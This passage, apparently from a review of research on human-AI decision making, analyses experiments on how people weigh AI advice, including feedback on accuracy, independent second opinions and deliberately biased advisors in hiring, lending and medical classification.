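Another option is not to show the person the advice at all. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) examined a procedure in which a person and a model judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the model's answer decides. The model's answer cannot anchor anyone's judgement, and nobody has to change an answer they have already recorded.

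If everyone's errors are independent, people are right with probability *h* and the model with probability *m*, the accuracy of this procedure is

$$hm + h^2(1 - m) + (1 - h)\,m\,h$$

The first term covers cases where the first person and the model are both right. In the second, the model is wrong and both people are right. In the third, the first person is wrong, and the model and the second person are right. If each person is right 70% of the time and the model is right 80% of the time, the result is 82.6%.

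A person's accuracy with advice depends on how often she follows it when she disagrees. Berger and colleagues found that, on average across their data, people who disagreed with the advice adopted it 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. If the person alone is right 70% of the time and the model 80%, as before, these rates give an accuracy of 75.4%, which is below the model's own.

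They tested the procedure on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. In all ten datasets, it was more accurate than giving people advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The gain came from cases where the first person and the model disagreed.

| Disagreements | Share of all cases | Right when people got advice | Right when a second person decided |
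|---|---|---|---|
| The model was right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| The model was wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People who got advice mostly kept their own answer. This helped when the model was wrong, but the model was more often right. The second person had no earlier answer to defend and chose the model's answer much more often. They were also right far less often when the model was wrong, which suggests that people and models tend to find the same cases hard. Their errors are therefore not independent in practice, so the formula is only a rough guide.

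Only five of the ten datasets had the same people judge the same cases with and without advice. For the other five, adoption rates must be estimated from averages over different people, which creates the same identification problem as in advice-first designs. This problem does not affect the comparison of final accuracy.

Berger and colleagues calculated the procedure's accuracy by combining answers that people had already given on their own, so nobody in the study worked under it. In a real office, the first person might take less care, knowing that a colleague will settle any disagreement. The procedure also takes more staff time, because the second person had to decide in 22% to 49% of cases. At that rate, 100 cases would take 122 to 149 human judgements. A fairer comparison might give the advice-taking group the same extra staff time.

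The procedure has little to gain when the model is very accurate. It corrects the model's mistakes when both people are right, but overrules a correct model when both are wrong. If people are right 70% of the time and errors are independent, these effects cancel out when the model is right about 84% of the time. Above that, the model alone is more accurate. In one dataset, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right only 51% of the time, while the model was right 87% of the time. With those figures, the formula gives the procedure an accuracy of about 70%. In three of the study's comparisons on those reviews, people who got explanations from the model did better than the procedure.

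An organisation may still want two people to be able to overrule a model, even if this makes decisions somewhat less accurate, because it needs someone who can answer for the decision. Agudo and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for courts and public offices, in which a person decides first, the AI gives a second opinion, and another person or a committee examines any discrepancy. Neither arrangement catches a mistake that the first person and the model both make. In the face-matching experiment, people's first answers matched the model's in 26% of the cases that it got wrong, and none of those errors would have been reviewed.

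## Letting people compare their own score with the model's

Most experiments on AI advice don't tell participants how often they or the model have been right. Berger and colleagues cite a review of 124 studies of AI-assisted decisions, only six of which gave participants outcome feedback.

### Four kinds of performance information

Researchers can tell participants about accuracy in four ways. They can state how accurate the model was on an earlier set of cases, reveal the outcome after each case, run a practice round with feedback before the main task, or show participants their own score next to the model's.

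| Information | What a participant can learn | What she still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Stated accuracy | How often the model was right on earlier cases | How good she is herself, and whether her cases resemble the earlier ones |
| Outcome feedback | Which cases she and the model get wrong | How often each is right in the long run, unless she keeps count over many cases |
| Practice round with feedback | The same, before her mistakes cost anything | Whether the main cases resemble the practice ones |
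| Score comparison | Who was right more often | On which cases she should trust the model |

People can easily misread a model's stated accuracy. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), a study of deception detection, found that people trusted a model more when they were told its accuracy than when they were told nothing, even if the figure was only 50%, which is no better than a coin toss when there are two possible answers. The effect almost disappeared when the researchers also explained the percentage as a frequency. In a loan prediction task, He and Buijsman used familiar analogies to explain stated accuracy. The analogies made the figure easier to understand, but people still did not rely on the model appropriately, possibly because they overestimated their own ability.

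Outcome feedback shows people where a model fails, which an overall percentage score cannot do. It may also help them judge explanations. In Berger and colleagues' re-analysis, when experiments provided AI explanations but no outcome feedback, people with AI clearly tended to do worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.31). When experiments provided both, people with AI tended to do better than that benchmark (*g* = 0.30), though the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48 and the feedback was not randomly assigned. Feedback can also mislead people, as it did in Green and Chen's study, where participants began guessing outcomes instead of estimating probabilities.

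The designer of a score comparison has to decide which of the participant's answers to count. Final answers partly reflect the model's advice. Suppose a participant is right 60% of the time alone, the model is right 80% of the time, and she follows it in half of their disagreements, regardless of which is right. Her final answers will be right 70% of the time, so the screen will show a gap of 10 points when the real gap is 20. Scoring her first answers avoids this, but it requires a judgement-first design.

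### Why people at work rarely get this information

In many jobs, people learn the outcomes of their decisions late or never. As Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) note in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, physicians often do not find out whether a diagnosis was right, and financial advisers may wait months or years to see how an investment turns out.

In other jobs, people learn the outcomes of only some decisions. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so if a loan officer turns down applicants whom the model would have accepted, nobody finds out whether they would have repaid. A score comparison therefore includes her mistaken approvals but not her mistaken refusals.

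An employer can usually get a stated accuracy from the model's developer. But that figure comes from test data, which may be very different from the cases staff see, a problem Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) raise in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*.

### How a short comparison can mislead

Suppose a person is right 70% of the time, a model is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Over 10 cases, the person will equal or beat the model with a probability of about 0.40. To calculate this, take each score the person could get, multiply its probability by the probability that the model scores no higher, and add up the results:

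$$P(\text{person equals or beats model}) = \sum_{k=0}^{10} P(\text{person gets } k)\; P(\text{model gets } k \text{ or fewer})$$

For example, the person gets exactly eight right with probability 0.233, and the model gets eight or fewer right with probability 0.624, so a score of eight contributes 0.146 to the total. The same calculation for longer comparisons gives these results.

| Number of cases | Probability that the person equals or beats the model |
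|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.06 |

After 10 cases, then, two people in five would seem, judging by their scores, to have no reason to defer to a model that is actually better than they are. Slightly under half of them would have tied with the model, and the rest would have beaten it.

The number of cases needed depends heavily on the gap in accuracy between the person and the model. If the model is right 75% of the time instead of 80%, the person still has a probability of about 0.24 of scoring at least as well as the model over 100 cases. If the model is right 95% of the time and the person 55%, that probability is only about 0.02 after 10 cases. A short comparison is therefore fairly safe when the model is far more accurate, but nearly useless when the two are close.

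The comparison is also less likely to mislead when the person and the model tend to fail on the same cases. In the first example, if their errors are independent, exactly one of them is right in 38% of cases, and only those cases affect the gap between their scores. If their errors overlap enough to reduce that share to 20%, the probability of a misleading result over 100 cases falls from 0.06 to about 0.01.

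A short comparison can still be better than none. For example, a person might be right 70% of the time if she ignored the model and 80% of the time if she always followed it. She could compare scores over 10 cases, then trust herself in all later cases if she tied or beat the model, and always follow the model if she did worse. On average, she would then be right about 76% of the time.

The cases people see can greatly affect how well their trust matches a model's performance, even when nobody tells them the outcomes. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 people in the United Kingdom a model's predictions for 15 images of skin lesions. They randomly varied what people learned about the model beforehand and which of five sets of images they saw. The match between people's trust and the model's performance varied much more with the set of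 images than with the introduction. This match did not improve over the 15 cases, but people had little chance to learn because they weren't told which predictions were right.

### Seeing a model make mistakes

A model that is right 80% of the time has about an 89% chance of making at least one mistake in 10 cases, so anyone who is shown the outcomes will soon see it fail. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people stop trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperforms human forecasters. People also lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake. In the experiments, participants could first observe performance and were later paid for accuracy.

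Later experiments with a similar design have not found that people generally abandon a model after seeing it fail. Yu and colleagues (2019) found that people's trust in a simple decision support system moved towards its accuracy over a series of interactions. Trust rose for systems that were right more than 70% of the time and fell for less accurate ones. In the speed-dating experiment described below, people followed a model more after they learned it had been wrong in a fifth of cases.

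One possible reason for the difference is that participants in the speed-dating experiment could accept or reject each prediction separately. In later work, Dietvorst and the same colleagues found that people were more willing to use an algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. Another possible reason is that the speed-dating participants saw only totals. Someone who reads that a model got 16 out of 20 right doesn't see any obvious mistakes it made. An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly varying both whether people make the final decision and whether they see individual errors or only a score.

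### Stated accuracy against observed accuracy

In a judgement-first experiment, Yin and colleagues asked 1,994 workers on Mechanical Turk to predict, for 40 speed dates, whether one person wanted to see the other again. They told some participants that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, and told others nothing. The researchers had built four models with these accuracies and chosen cases on which all four made the same predictions, so they could state different figures without lying. After 20 cases, participants saw their own score and the model's, which was always 80%.

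Before this screen, people told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than people told that it was 60% or 70% accurate, or told nothing. Stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in participants' switch rates before the screen and only 1.4% after it, although the effect was still detectable. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

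In another experiment, with 1,042 people, the researchers set the model's accuracy on the first 20 cases at 55%, 80% or 100%. On the remaining 20 cases, everyone saw identical predictions, which were right 80% of the time. People who had seen a better score in the first half followed the model more in the second half, and the differences in switch rates were very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻⁸). For the 55% and 100% groups, the model's score on the first 20 cases was therefore a misleading guide to its accuracy on the next 20.

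Stated accuracy still had an effect in this experiment, even on people who had seen the model get only 55% right. No such effect was detectable in an earlier, smaller experiment with 757 people, but that experiment compared stated accuracies of 60% and 90%, while this one compared 50% and 90%. Yin and colleagues suggest that the wider gap made the effect easier to detect. The earlier result is therefore weak evidence that people ignore a stated figure once they have seen a model do badly.

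Ignoring the model's stated accuracy would often be reasonable. A model that is right 90% of the time on cases like these will get 11 or fewer out of 20 right only about six times in 100,000. A participant who was told the model was 90% accurate and then saw it get 55% right had good reason to conclude that the 90% figure did not apply to her cases.

### Do people compare themselves with the model?

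Yin and colleagues also looked at why people changed how much they followed the model after seeing the scores. People told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate did not follow it less after seeing it score 80%, which suggests that they were not mainly comparing its observed accuracy with its stated accuracy. Among people who were told 60% and whose own score fell between that and the observed 80%, the switch rate rose by 15 percentage points for those without a bonus and 11 for those with one. This rise would be expected if people compared their own score with the model's observed score, whereas comparing it with the stated accuracy should have made them follow the model less.

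But everyone in these experiments saw the score screen, so some of the rise could have come from tiredness or practice. The experiments show that the model's score affects reliance, but the researchers did not vary whether people saw their own score, so we cannot tell how much the comparison adds. A direct test would randomly assign people to see only the model's score, only their own, both or neither.

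There was an exception among people who were told the model was 90% accurate but then saw it score 55%. Even those who had scored below 55% themselves did not follow the model more. The large gap between the stated and observed accuracy may have made them doubt the model in general.

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) used the same layout in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* and added the model's confidence in each prediction. They found that people's willingness to follow the model generally depended more on its stated and observed accuracy than on its confidence. That could be a problem, because an accuracy score is the same for every case, while confidence can help people decide which predictions to question.

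### People who overestimate their own score

In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people logic questions with four possible answers, again in a judgement-first design. The AI was right on four of the six questions in each set. After each set, participants estimated how many of their final answers were right. The researchers then grouped participants by whether they had underestimated or overestimated their score on the first set.

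| First set of six questions | Underestimated | Estimated correctly | Overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers right | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when they disagreed | 50% | 53% | 32% |

He and colleagues conclude that people who overestimate themselves rely too little on AI and do worse as a result. This is plausible, but the way they formed the groups would produce much of this pattern anyway. Suppose everyone is equally able, has a two in three chance of getting each question right, and estimates their score as four. By luck alone, 32% of people would score three or less and count as overestimators. They would get 44% of the questions right on average, while the 35% who counted as underestimators would get 88% right.

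Luck alone would not explain why the overestimators switched less often, but their low reliance on the AI could have caused the overestimation. The AI was right more often than the participants, so rejecting its advice tended to lower their scores. Someone who rejected good advice and did not realise it was good would then count as having overestimated herself. Researchers could avoid both problems by measuring overestimation on one set of questions, answered without AI, and reliance on another.

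Between the two sets, all participants answered the same four questions, but only half received feedback and, when they were wrong, an explanation of their mistake. Among the 87 people who received feedback and had misjudged their first score, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. He and colleagues take this as evidence that the tutorial improved self-assessment. But they left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right, so the people who remained had more room to improve than to get worse. In the example above, where nobody learns anything and everyone guesses four again, the same selection would make the average error fall from 1.31 to 0.88.

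Luck could also explain why the underestimators' accuracy dropped from 73% to 55% after the tutorial, while the overestimators' rose from 46% to 51%. People selected for an unusually good or bad score tend to score closer to the average the next time. Because the researchers assigned the tutorial at random, it is fairer to compare everyone who received it with everyone who did not. That comparison showed no significant effect on accuracy or reliance in the second set.

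The tutorial also understated the AI's accuracy. The AI was right on two of the tutorial's four questions, compared with four out of six in the main sets. A participant who paid close attention would have learned to trust the AI less than its accuracy in the main sets justified.

### Equal scores, different mistakes

Two models can have the same score but make very different mistakes. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, tested whether this matters. They first asked 305 people to judge whether defendants would reoffend, whether faces belonged to people over 21, and whether speed daters wanted to meet again. They then simulated equally accurate models that erred on the cases most people got wrong, on the cases most people got right, or at random.

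Another 596 people each judged 50 cases in one of these tasks with one of the models. In the first 25, they learned after each case whether they and the model had been right, but earned no bonus. In the last 25, they got no feedback after each case and gained or lost 10 cents per answer. At the end of each half, they estimated their own accuracy and the model's, and then saw the true figures.

People rated the model with humanlike errors about six percentage points more accurate than the one that failed on easy cases, although the two were equally accurate. When they disagreed with a model, they switched to its answer 43% of the time if its errors were humanlike and 26% if it failed on easy cases. They followed the model with humanlike errors more often whether it was right or wrong, so the similarity did not help them tell good advice from bad.

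It may still have been sensible to follow the humanlike model more. When there are two options, a person is right with probability *h*, the model with probability *m*, and they disagree in a share *d* of cases, then

$$\text{share of disagreements in which the model is right} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{m - h}{2d}$$

If a model is more accurate than a person by a given amount, it is right in a larger share of their disagreements when they disagree less often. People disagreed with the humanlike model in about 26% of cases and with the model that failed on easy cases in about 57%. The models were on average about 12 points more accurate than people alone. The formula then implies that the humanlike model was right in about 73% of disagreements and the other model in about 61%. So people were right to give the humanlike model more weight when it contradicted them, even though they misjudged which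 model was more accurate overall.

They could not have learned this from a score comparison, because both models had the same score. Researchers could instead report how often the person and the model were each right when they disagreed, which is what a person needs to know when deciding whether to switch answers.

People switched about seven percentage points more often in the second half than in the first. We can't tell whether practice with feedback made them more willing to take advice, because the bonus began and the feedback after each case stopped at the same point. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues note that learning or tiredness could also have played a part. Measuring the effect of a practice round would require a group that skips it.

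### Telling people that an advisor is poor

People with no performance information rely on what they expect of AI. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) asked people to read transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person. Participants picked the contestant they thought was telling the truth, then saw an AI's choice and could switch to it. GPT-4, a language model, had guessed correctly on 56% of 132 transcripts, and the researchers used its guesses to construct advisors that were right on one, two or three transcripts out of five. They told only some participants how accurate their advisor was.

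When people did not know that their advisor was right only 20% of the time, they were less accurate than they had been on their own. When they knew, they relied on it less and their accuracy did not drop. The 60% advisor improved people's accuracy whether or not they knew how good it was, while the 40% advisor did not improve it in either case. Bhattacharya and colleagues also asked people how well they expected the AI to do. Those who relied too much on the weaker advisors had overestimated those advisors' accuracy.

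The effect of disclosure is easy to interpret because participants with the same advisor read the same transcripts. Comparing advisors is harder because each came with its own five transcripts. Participants' own answers were worse than chance on the 20% advisor's transcripts and better than chance on the others, which suggests that they and GPT-4 found some of the same contestants convincing.

The answer format also limited what people could do with the information. If an advisor choosing among three contestants is right 20% of the time, each of the two it didn't pick has a 40% chance on average of being correct. Someone who had picked the same contestant as the AI should then have changed her answer, but she could only keep it or adopt the AI's, which was the same.

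### When people never find out who was right

To mirror professional work, Wolczynski and colleagues never told participants whether they or the AI had been right. In their experiment, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions with advice from an AI. Each decision had four or five options, two of which were good. One group got advice every time. The other group read that the AI would give recommendations when it judged its input to be beneficial, but got none on two decisions that the researchers had actually chosen at random. Both groups got the same kind of advice on the last two decisions.

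| Adopted the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions | Advice every time | Advice sometimes withheld |
|---|---|---|
| High self-rated expertise (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Withholding some advice affected self-rated experts differently from the others (p = 0.016 with the researchers' statistical controls). Most of the difference comes from the rise among the self-rated experts, and the fall among the others could easily be chance. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the rise to mental effort, arguing that confident people find it tiring to keep weighing advice against their own view.

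The instructions could also explain the result, because participants who had read that the AI gave advice only when it could help had a reason to take that advice more seriously. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of getting less advice, and the researchers say they deliberately tested the two together.

The large difference between the two rows also shows how much people's opinion of themselves can matter when they have no scores, though the researchers did not assign expertise at random. A low acceptance rate here does not mean that people made bad decisions, because if someone had already chosen one of the two good options, the AI recommended the other, and she lost nothing by keeping her choice. The experiment also does not show what effect the lack of feedback had, because no group received feedback.

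### When is it a mistake to follow wrong advice?

Researchers often describe participants who follow wrong advice as biased. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that the label is justified only if the participants had enough information to work out the best decision. They examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. The 39 studies whose task had a right answer all drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information, three of them only in some conditions.

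By this standard, participants need to know what options they have, how the researchers will score their answers, and enough about the cases and the model to work out how likely each answer is to be right. Telling them the model's accuracy is often not enough. Hullman and colleagues use an invented study in which people decide whether to book flights that may be delayed. Suppose the researchers tell participants that a model is right 80% of the time, for both delayed and punctual flights. If 100 out of 1,000 flights are delayed, the model will correctly flag 80 of them and wrongly flag 180 punctual ones, so only 31% of its warnings will be right. If 500 are delayed, 80% of its warnings will be right. Participants therefore need to know how common delays are to judge whether to believe a warning.

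The scoring has to be clear as well. Only seven of the 39 studies evaluated answers by the same rule that determined participants' pay, and 14 paid everyone a flat amount. If failing to predict a delay is much worse than avoiding a flight that would have been on time, a participant can be right to act on a warning that is probably false, even if the researcher records a wrong answer.

When participants have this information, a researcher can ask where they went wrong. They may have started with a false idea of how common delays are, misread the display, failed to update their beliefs properly, or chosen badly given what they believed. Without it, the researcher can't distinguish these errors from reasonable guesses about things the study left out.

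Hullman and colleagues found that even studies with enough information rarely compared people with the best result they could have achieved. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses as its baseline the better result of always following the person or always following the AI. For the person who is right 70% of the time and the model that is right 80%, the baseline is 80%. If the person scores 75% while knowing both figures, they have used the advice badly, but if they knew neither, 75% may be as good as anyone could expect.

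One objection is that people at work rarely have this much information, so we may learn little about them from an experiment that supplies it. A loan officer may not know how accurate her model is, how common defaults are, or what a wrong refusal costs the bank. Hullman and colleagues reply that leaving information out does not make an experiment realistic. The loan officer can fill the gaps with her own goals and years of experience, while a participant who came for a few dollars can only guess what the researcher has in mind.

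Both kinds of study are useful. If participants know their own accuracy and the model's, the study tests how well they use that information. If they don't, it tests how people behave without it, and the researcher can report that they followed wrong advice without calling them irrational. An applicant who is wrongly refused a loan suffers the same harm whether bank staff lacked the information or misused it, but the remedy differs. If staff lacked it, the bank can measure the model's accuracy and tell them. If they misused it, the bank needs a different display, different training or a different division of work.

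Some experiments give participants conflicting figures for the model's accuracy. The speed-dating participants who were told 90% and then saw 55% were not told which figure applied to the remaining cases. Hullman and colleagues describe this kind of mismatch as the most common way in which studies gave participants information that was sufficient but wrong. The design is reasonable for studying how people react to conflicting evidence, but it gives no clear standard for calling their reactions mistaken.

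A designer can also test both situations in one experiment by randomly choosing which participants are told the model's accuracy, their own accuracy without help, and how common each outcome is. If the informed participants follow wrong advice less often than the uninformed group, the difference shows how much of the problem was due to missing information. Bhattacharya and colleagues did part of this by telling some participants the AI's accuracy, which was enough to prevent the harm from the 20% advisor.

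## Using a model known to be biased

A hiring model that is right 80% of the time might still make most of its mistakes by rejecting qualified women. Researchers test whether people notice and correct a pattern like this by giving them advice from a model that the researchers know is biased. The racial disparity that Green and Chen reported is a different problem, because it lay in how people responded to a risk score.

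### Who knows about the bias, and where it comes from

If only the researcher knows that the model is biased, the experiment tests whether participants notice and correct the bias unprompted. If the researcher also tells participants, the experiment tests whether and how they act on that knowledge. People who fail to spot a bias might readily correct it once told about it. Others might know about it and still follow the advice because they think the model is accurate or that their employer wants them to use it.

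Experiments also differ in whether researchers invent the bias, copy its size from a real tool, or use a model that learned it from data. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) used both invented bias and bias copied in size from a real tool. Their résumé-screening experiment involved 528 people in the United States and covered 16 occupations, half of them high-status, such as nurse practitioner, and half low-status, such as housekeeper. In each of four rounds, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. These four were about equally qualified, while the fifth was plainly unqualified and served as an attention check. The résumés signalled race through names and memberships of student and heritage associations.

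Participants had no advice in the first round. In the other three, they had neutral, moderately biased and severely biased advice, in random order. To set the moderate bias, the researchers had three real language models rank résumés and measured how often White candidates ranked highest. They invented the severe bias, in which the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Some participants saw these biases with the favored group reversed.

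In *When Bias Backfires*, Kuhl and Bush (2025) designed an AI's gender bias themselves. Participants chose between two job candidates 20 times alone, 20 times with the AI's recommendations, and 20 times alone again. Profiles gave scores for experience, education, references and soft skills, and only the photograph showed the candidate's gender. In each set of 20, 14 pairs were a man and a woman. In these pairs, the AI always recommended the man to two of the four groups of participants and the woman to the other two. One group of each kind also saw counterfactual explanations of what would have changed the recommendation, such as a higher education score for the rejected candidate.

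In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) used real models and told participants about the models' bias. They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to repay. They then trained models to predict how well each person would do. The "generic" models used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" models left both out. Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each made 12 choices between pairs of these people, deciding whom to hire or lend to. They earned more if the person they hired had done more sums or the person they lent to had repaid more. Professionals with a generic model read that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and those with a fair model read that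 relying on it would not.

A model can also be biased about a type of case rather than a group of people. Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, asked 86 medical students to classify images of tissue samples for an invented disease. Each sample had dark and light cells, and the more common colour decided whether it was positive or negative. Half the students got advice from a simulated AI, which was correct for 50 of the 60 samples but wrong for the ten that had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

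| Experiment | Source of the bias | Participants told? | Where the bias could show | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé screening | Copied from real models, or invented | No | One round at each level | The same people with no advice and with neutral advice |
| Pairs of job candidates | Invented | No | 14 of the 20 decisions with AI | The same people before the AI, and groups with the opposite bias |
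| Hiring and lending professionals | Learned from real data | Yes | Pairs that differed in gender or nationality | Groups with no AI and with a fair model |
| Tissue samples | Invented | No | 10 of the 60 cases with AI | A group with no AI |

None of these researchers gave the same biased model to some people with a disclosure and to others without one, so none of the experiments measures the effect of disclosure.

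### What researchers gain and lose by building the bias in

When a real model ranks a woman below a man, it may be hard to tell whether the model is biased or the man is the better candidate. A researcher who writes the advice instead of using a real model knows which recommendations the bias has changed. Wilson and colleagues got much the same certainty by making the candidates equally qualified, so that only race could explain a consistent preference.

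A built-in bias also occurs often enough to study. Suppose a real tool's bias changes 3% of its recommendations. A participant who judges 40 cases would see about one of them, and three participants in ten would see none, since 0.97⁴⁰ is about 0.30. With 200 participants, the researcher would have about 240 affected cases and could estimate a switch rate near 50% to within about 6 percentage points. If a built-in bias changed half of the recommendations, there would be 4,000 affected cases and the margin would be about 1.5 points. Both margins are somewhat too small because they ignore that answers from the same person tend to be similar.

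The drawback is that the bias no longer has its natural size or frequency. In the real language models that Wilson and colleagues tested, the share of rankings that favoured White candidates ranged from 61% to 84%, depending on the racial comparison and the status of the job. In the severe condition, the share was 100% or 0%. Kuhl and Bush's AI favoured the same gender in every mixed pair, and a real tool that did so would probably fail a basic audit.

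An experiment also changes how easily an attentive user could notice the bias, and a larger bias is not always easier to notice. In Wilson and colleagues' résumé experiment, each participant saw the severe bias in only one round. An AI that picked two of the four qualified candidates at random would pick both White ones one time in six, so a single round gave participants almost no evidence of whether the AI was biased. In Kuhl and Bush's experiment, by contrast, an AI that chose by coin toss would favour the same gender in all 14 mixed pairs only about once in 8,000 sessions, so participants had enough evidence to detect the bias.

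### How closely people followed the advice

For high-status jobs, Wilson and colleagues estimated the following probabilities that a participant would choose more White candidates than others.

| Advice | Share of advice favouring White candidates | Participants who chose more White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
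| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

People's choices followed the advice closely in both directions. Participants had to choose three people, and the researchers dropped every round in which someone chose the unqualified candidate, so exactly one of the four qualified candidates missed out in each remaining round. With the severe bias towards White candidates, that person was not White in 90% of rounds, which is easy to misread as 90% of White candidates getting an interview. Each White candidate had about a 95% chance of an interview and each of the others about 55%, still a very large gap of 40 points between equally qualified people. If race made no difference, each would have had a 75% chance.

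Readers should also check the direction of each bias before quoting the results for low-status jobs, because two conditions with the same label favoured different candidates. Wilson and colleagues call a bias "congruent" if it matches common American stereotypes. For low-status jobs, their severe congruent bias favoured non-White candidates, but their moderate congruent bias copied the real language models, which favoured White candidates for these jobs too.

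Because the candidates were equally qualified, following the advice was not a mistake in any single round. It also didn't affect participants' pay, since everyone received $8.65. The experiment shows that people let an AI break ties, but not whether they would pass over a clearly better candidate on its advice. The usual measures of overreliance don't apply either, because they require each piece of advice to be right or wrong. The harm is visible only when the researcher adds up many people's choices.

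The hiring and lending professionals were far less willing to follow advice. When the AI graded one applicant two levels above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had ignored the grades. Human resources staff with the generic model hired people who did 59.9 sums on average, while the people it recommended did 64.8. Always following its recommendations would have earned the staff about 84 cents more on the one decision that determined their bonus. The true advantage of following the model may be smaller, because the applicants came from the 528 people on whom the researchers had trained the models, and models usually do worse on new people.

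The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a short summary of the study, stresses that people were just as likely to follow a fair AI as a discriminatory one, and concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The finding is accurate, but the professionals mostly ignored both systems, so it does not mean that they obediently followed the discriminatory one. They still chose fewer Italians when they had the generic model.

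Several differences besides disclosure could help explain why the AI influenced these professionals less than the résumé screeners. The professionals had relevant experience, earned money for good choices, and could see a separate grade for each of an applicant's characteristics. They had also stated their own preferences among applicants before seeing any advice, which may have made them more inclined to stick to those preferences.

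### Noticing a bias and resisting it

Only 8 of Kuhl and Bush's 294 participants mentioned a systematic bias when asked whether they had noticed anything about the AI. The question was optional, and about a third of participants said they had noticed nothing or gave no answer, so a few more may have seen the bias without reporting it. But 51 participants tried to work out how the AI made its choices, suggesting, for example, that it gave extra weight to education or preferred the candidate on the left.

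The favoured candidate always scored higher on at least one characteristic, so there was usually a reasonable case for the recommendation, which made the bias harder to notice. Participants followed the AI about 70% of the time when the candidates' qualifications were comparable. Kuhl and Bush conclude that oversight may fail when people do not consciously notice a bias. The evidence supports them for this setting, since hardly anyone reported the pattern after seeing it across 14 decisions.

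The medical students are even better evidence of weak oversight, because they could do the task, judging which of two colours covered more of an image, without help. On the ten samples that the AI got wrong, students made errors 1% of the time without AI and 35% of the time with it. Many of them accepted wrong answers from the AI when they could have seen the right ones themselves. The 35% figure can't be assumed to apply to doctors reading real scans, who have more training but also face harder images.

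Participants' resistance to an obvious bias is weak evidence of how they would handle a subtle one. They may have recognised a familiar stereotype or seen that the advice contradicted the evidence, as the wrong assessments did in Agudo and colleagues' experiment with clear witness statements. Both clues may be missing when the bias is small or unfamiliar.

The résumé experiment gives a hint of this. Among people who said afterwards that the AI's advice had not been important to them, severe bias that matched common stereotypes changed the probability of choosing more White candidates by only 4 percentage points on average. An equally severe bias in the opposite direction changed it by 49 points. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the stereotypical bias was more obvious to people. The analysis was exploratory, and people may have judged how important the advice was by looking back at their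 own choices. Still, a researcher who had tested only the stereotypical bias would have concluded that biased advice barely affected these people.

Telling people about a bias may not make them see the model as unfair. Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals rated the generic and fair models as about equally fair, although the instructions had explained the difference. Some may have skimmed the instructions. Others may have thought using nationality was reasonable if it helped to predict repayment. The 13 participants interviewed later generally put their employer's interests ahead of challenging its norms, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. Someone who thinks this way could know about a bias and still think that fixing it was someone else's job.

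Wilson and colleagues also tested an indirect warning. Some participants took an implicit association test before screening résumés, and others took it afterwards. The test uses reaction times to measure how closely people associate a racial group with high or low status, and some employers use it in training on unconscious bias. People who took it first tended to make less stereotypical choices, by about 13 percentage points in several comparisons. The overall pattern was statistically significant (p = 0.006), but none of the individual comparisons was. Test scores did not predict people's choices, so if the test helped, it probably did so by making them think about stereotypes.

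### Bias that remains after the advice stops

A biased model might also change how people judge later cases on their own. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) reports three experiments with a simulated medical task, in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors when they no longer had its help.

The study of medical students found the same thing. After the first 60 samples, both groups classified 25 more without advice. On samples with 40% dark cells, students who had used the AI made errors 26% of the time, compared with 1% for the others. Both groups also saw five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. Students who had used the AI classified 76% of these in the direction of its earlier errors, compared with 39% for the others.

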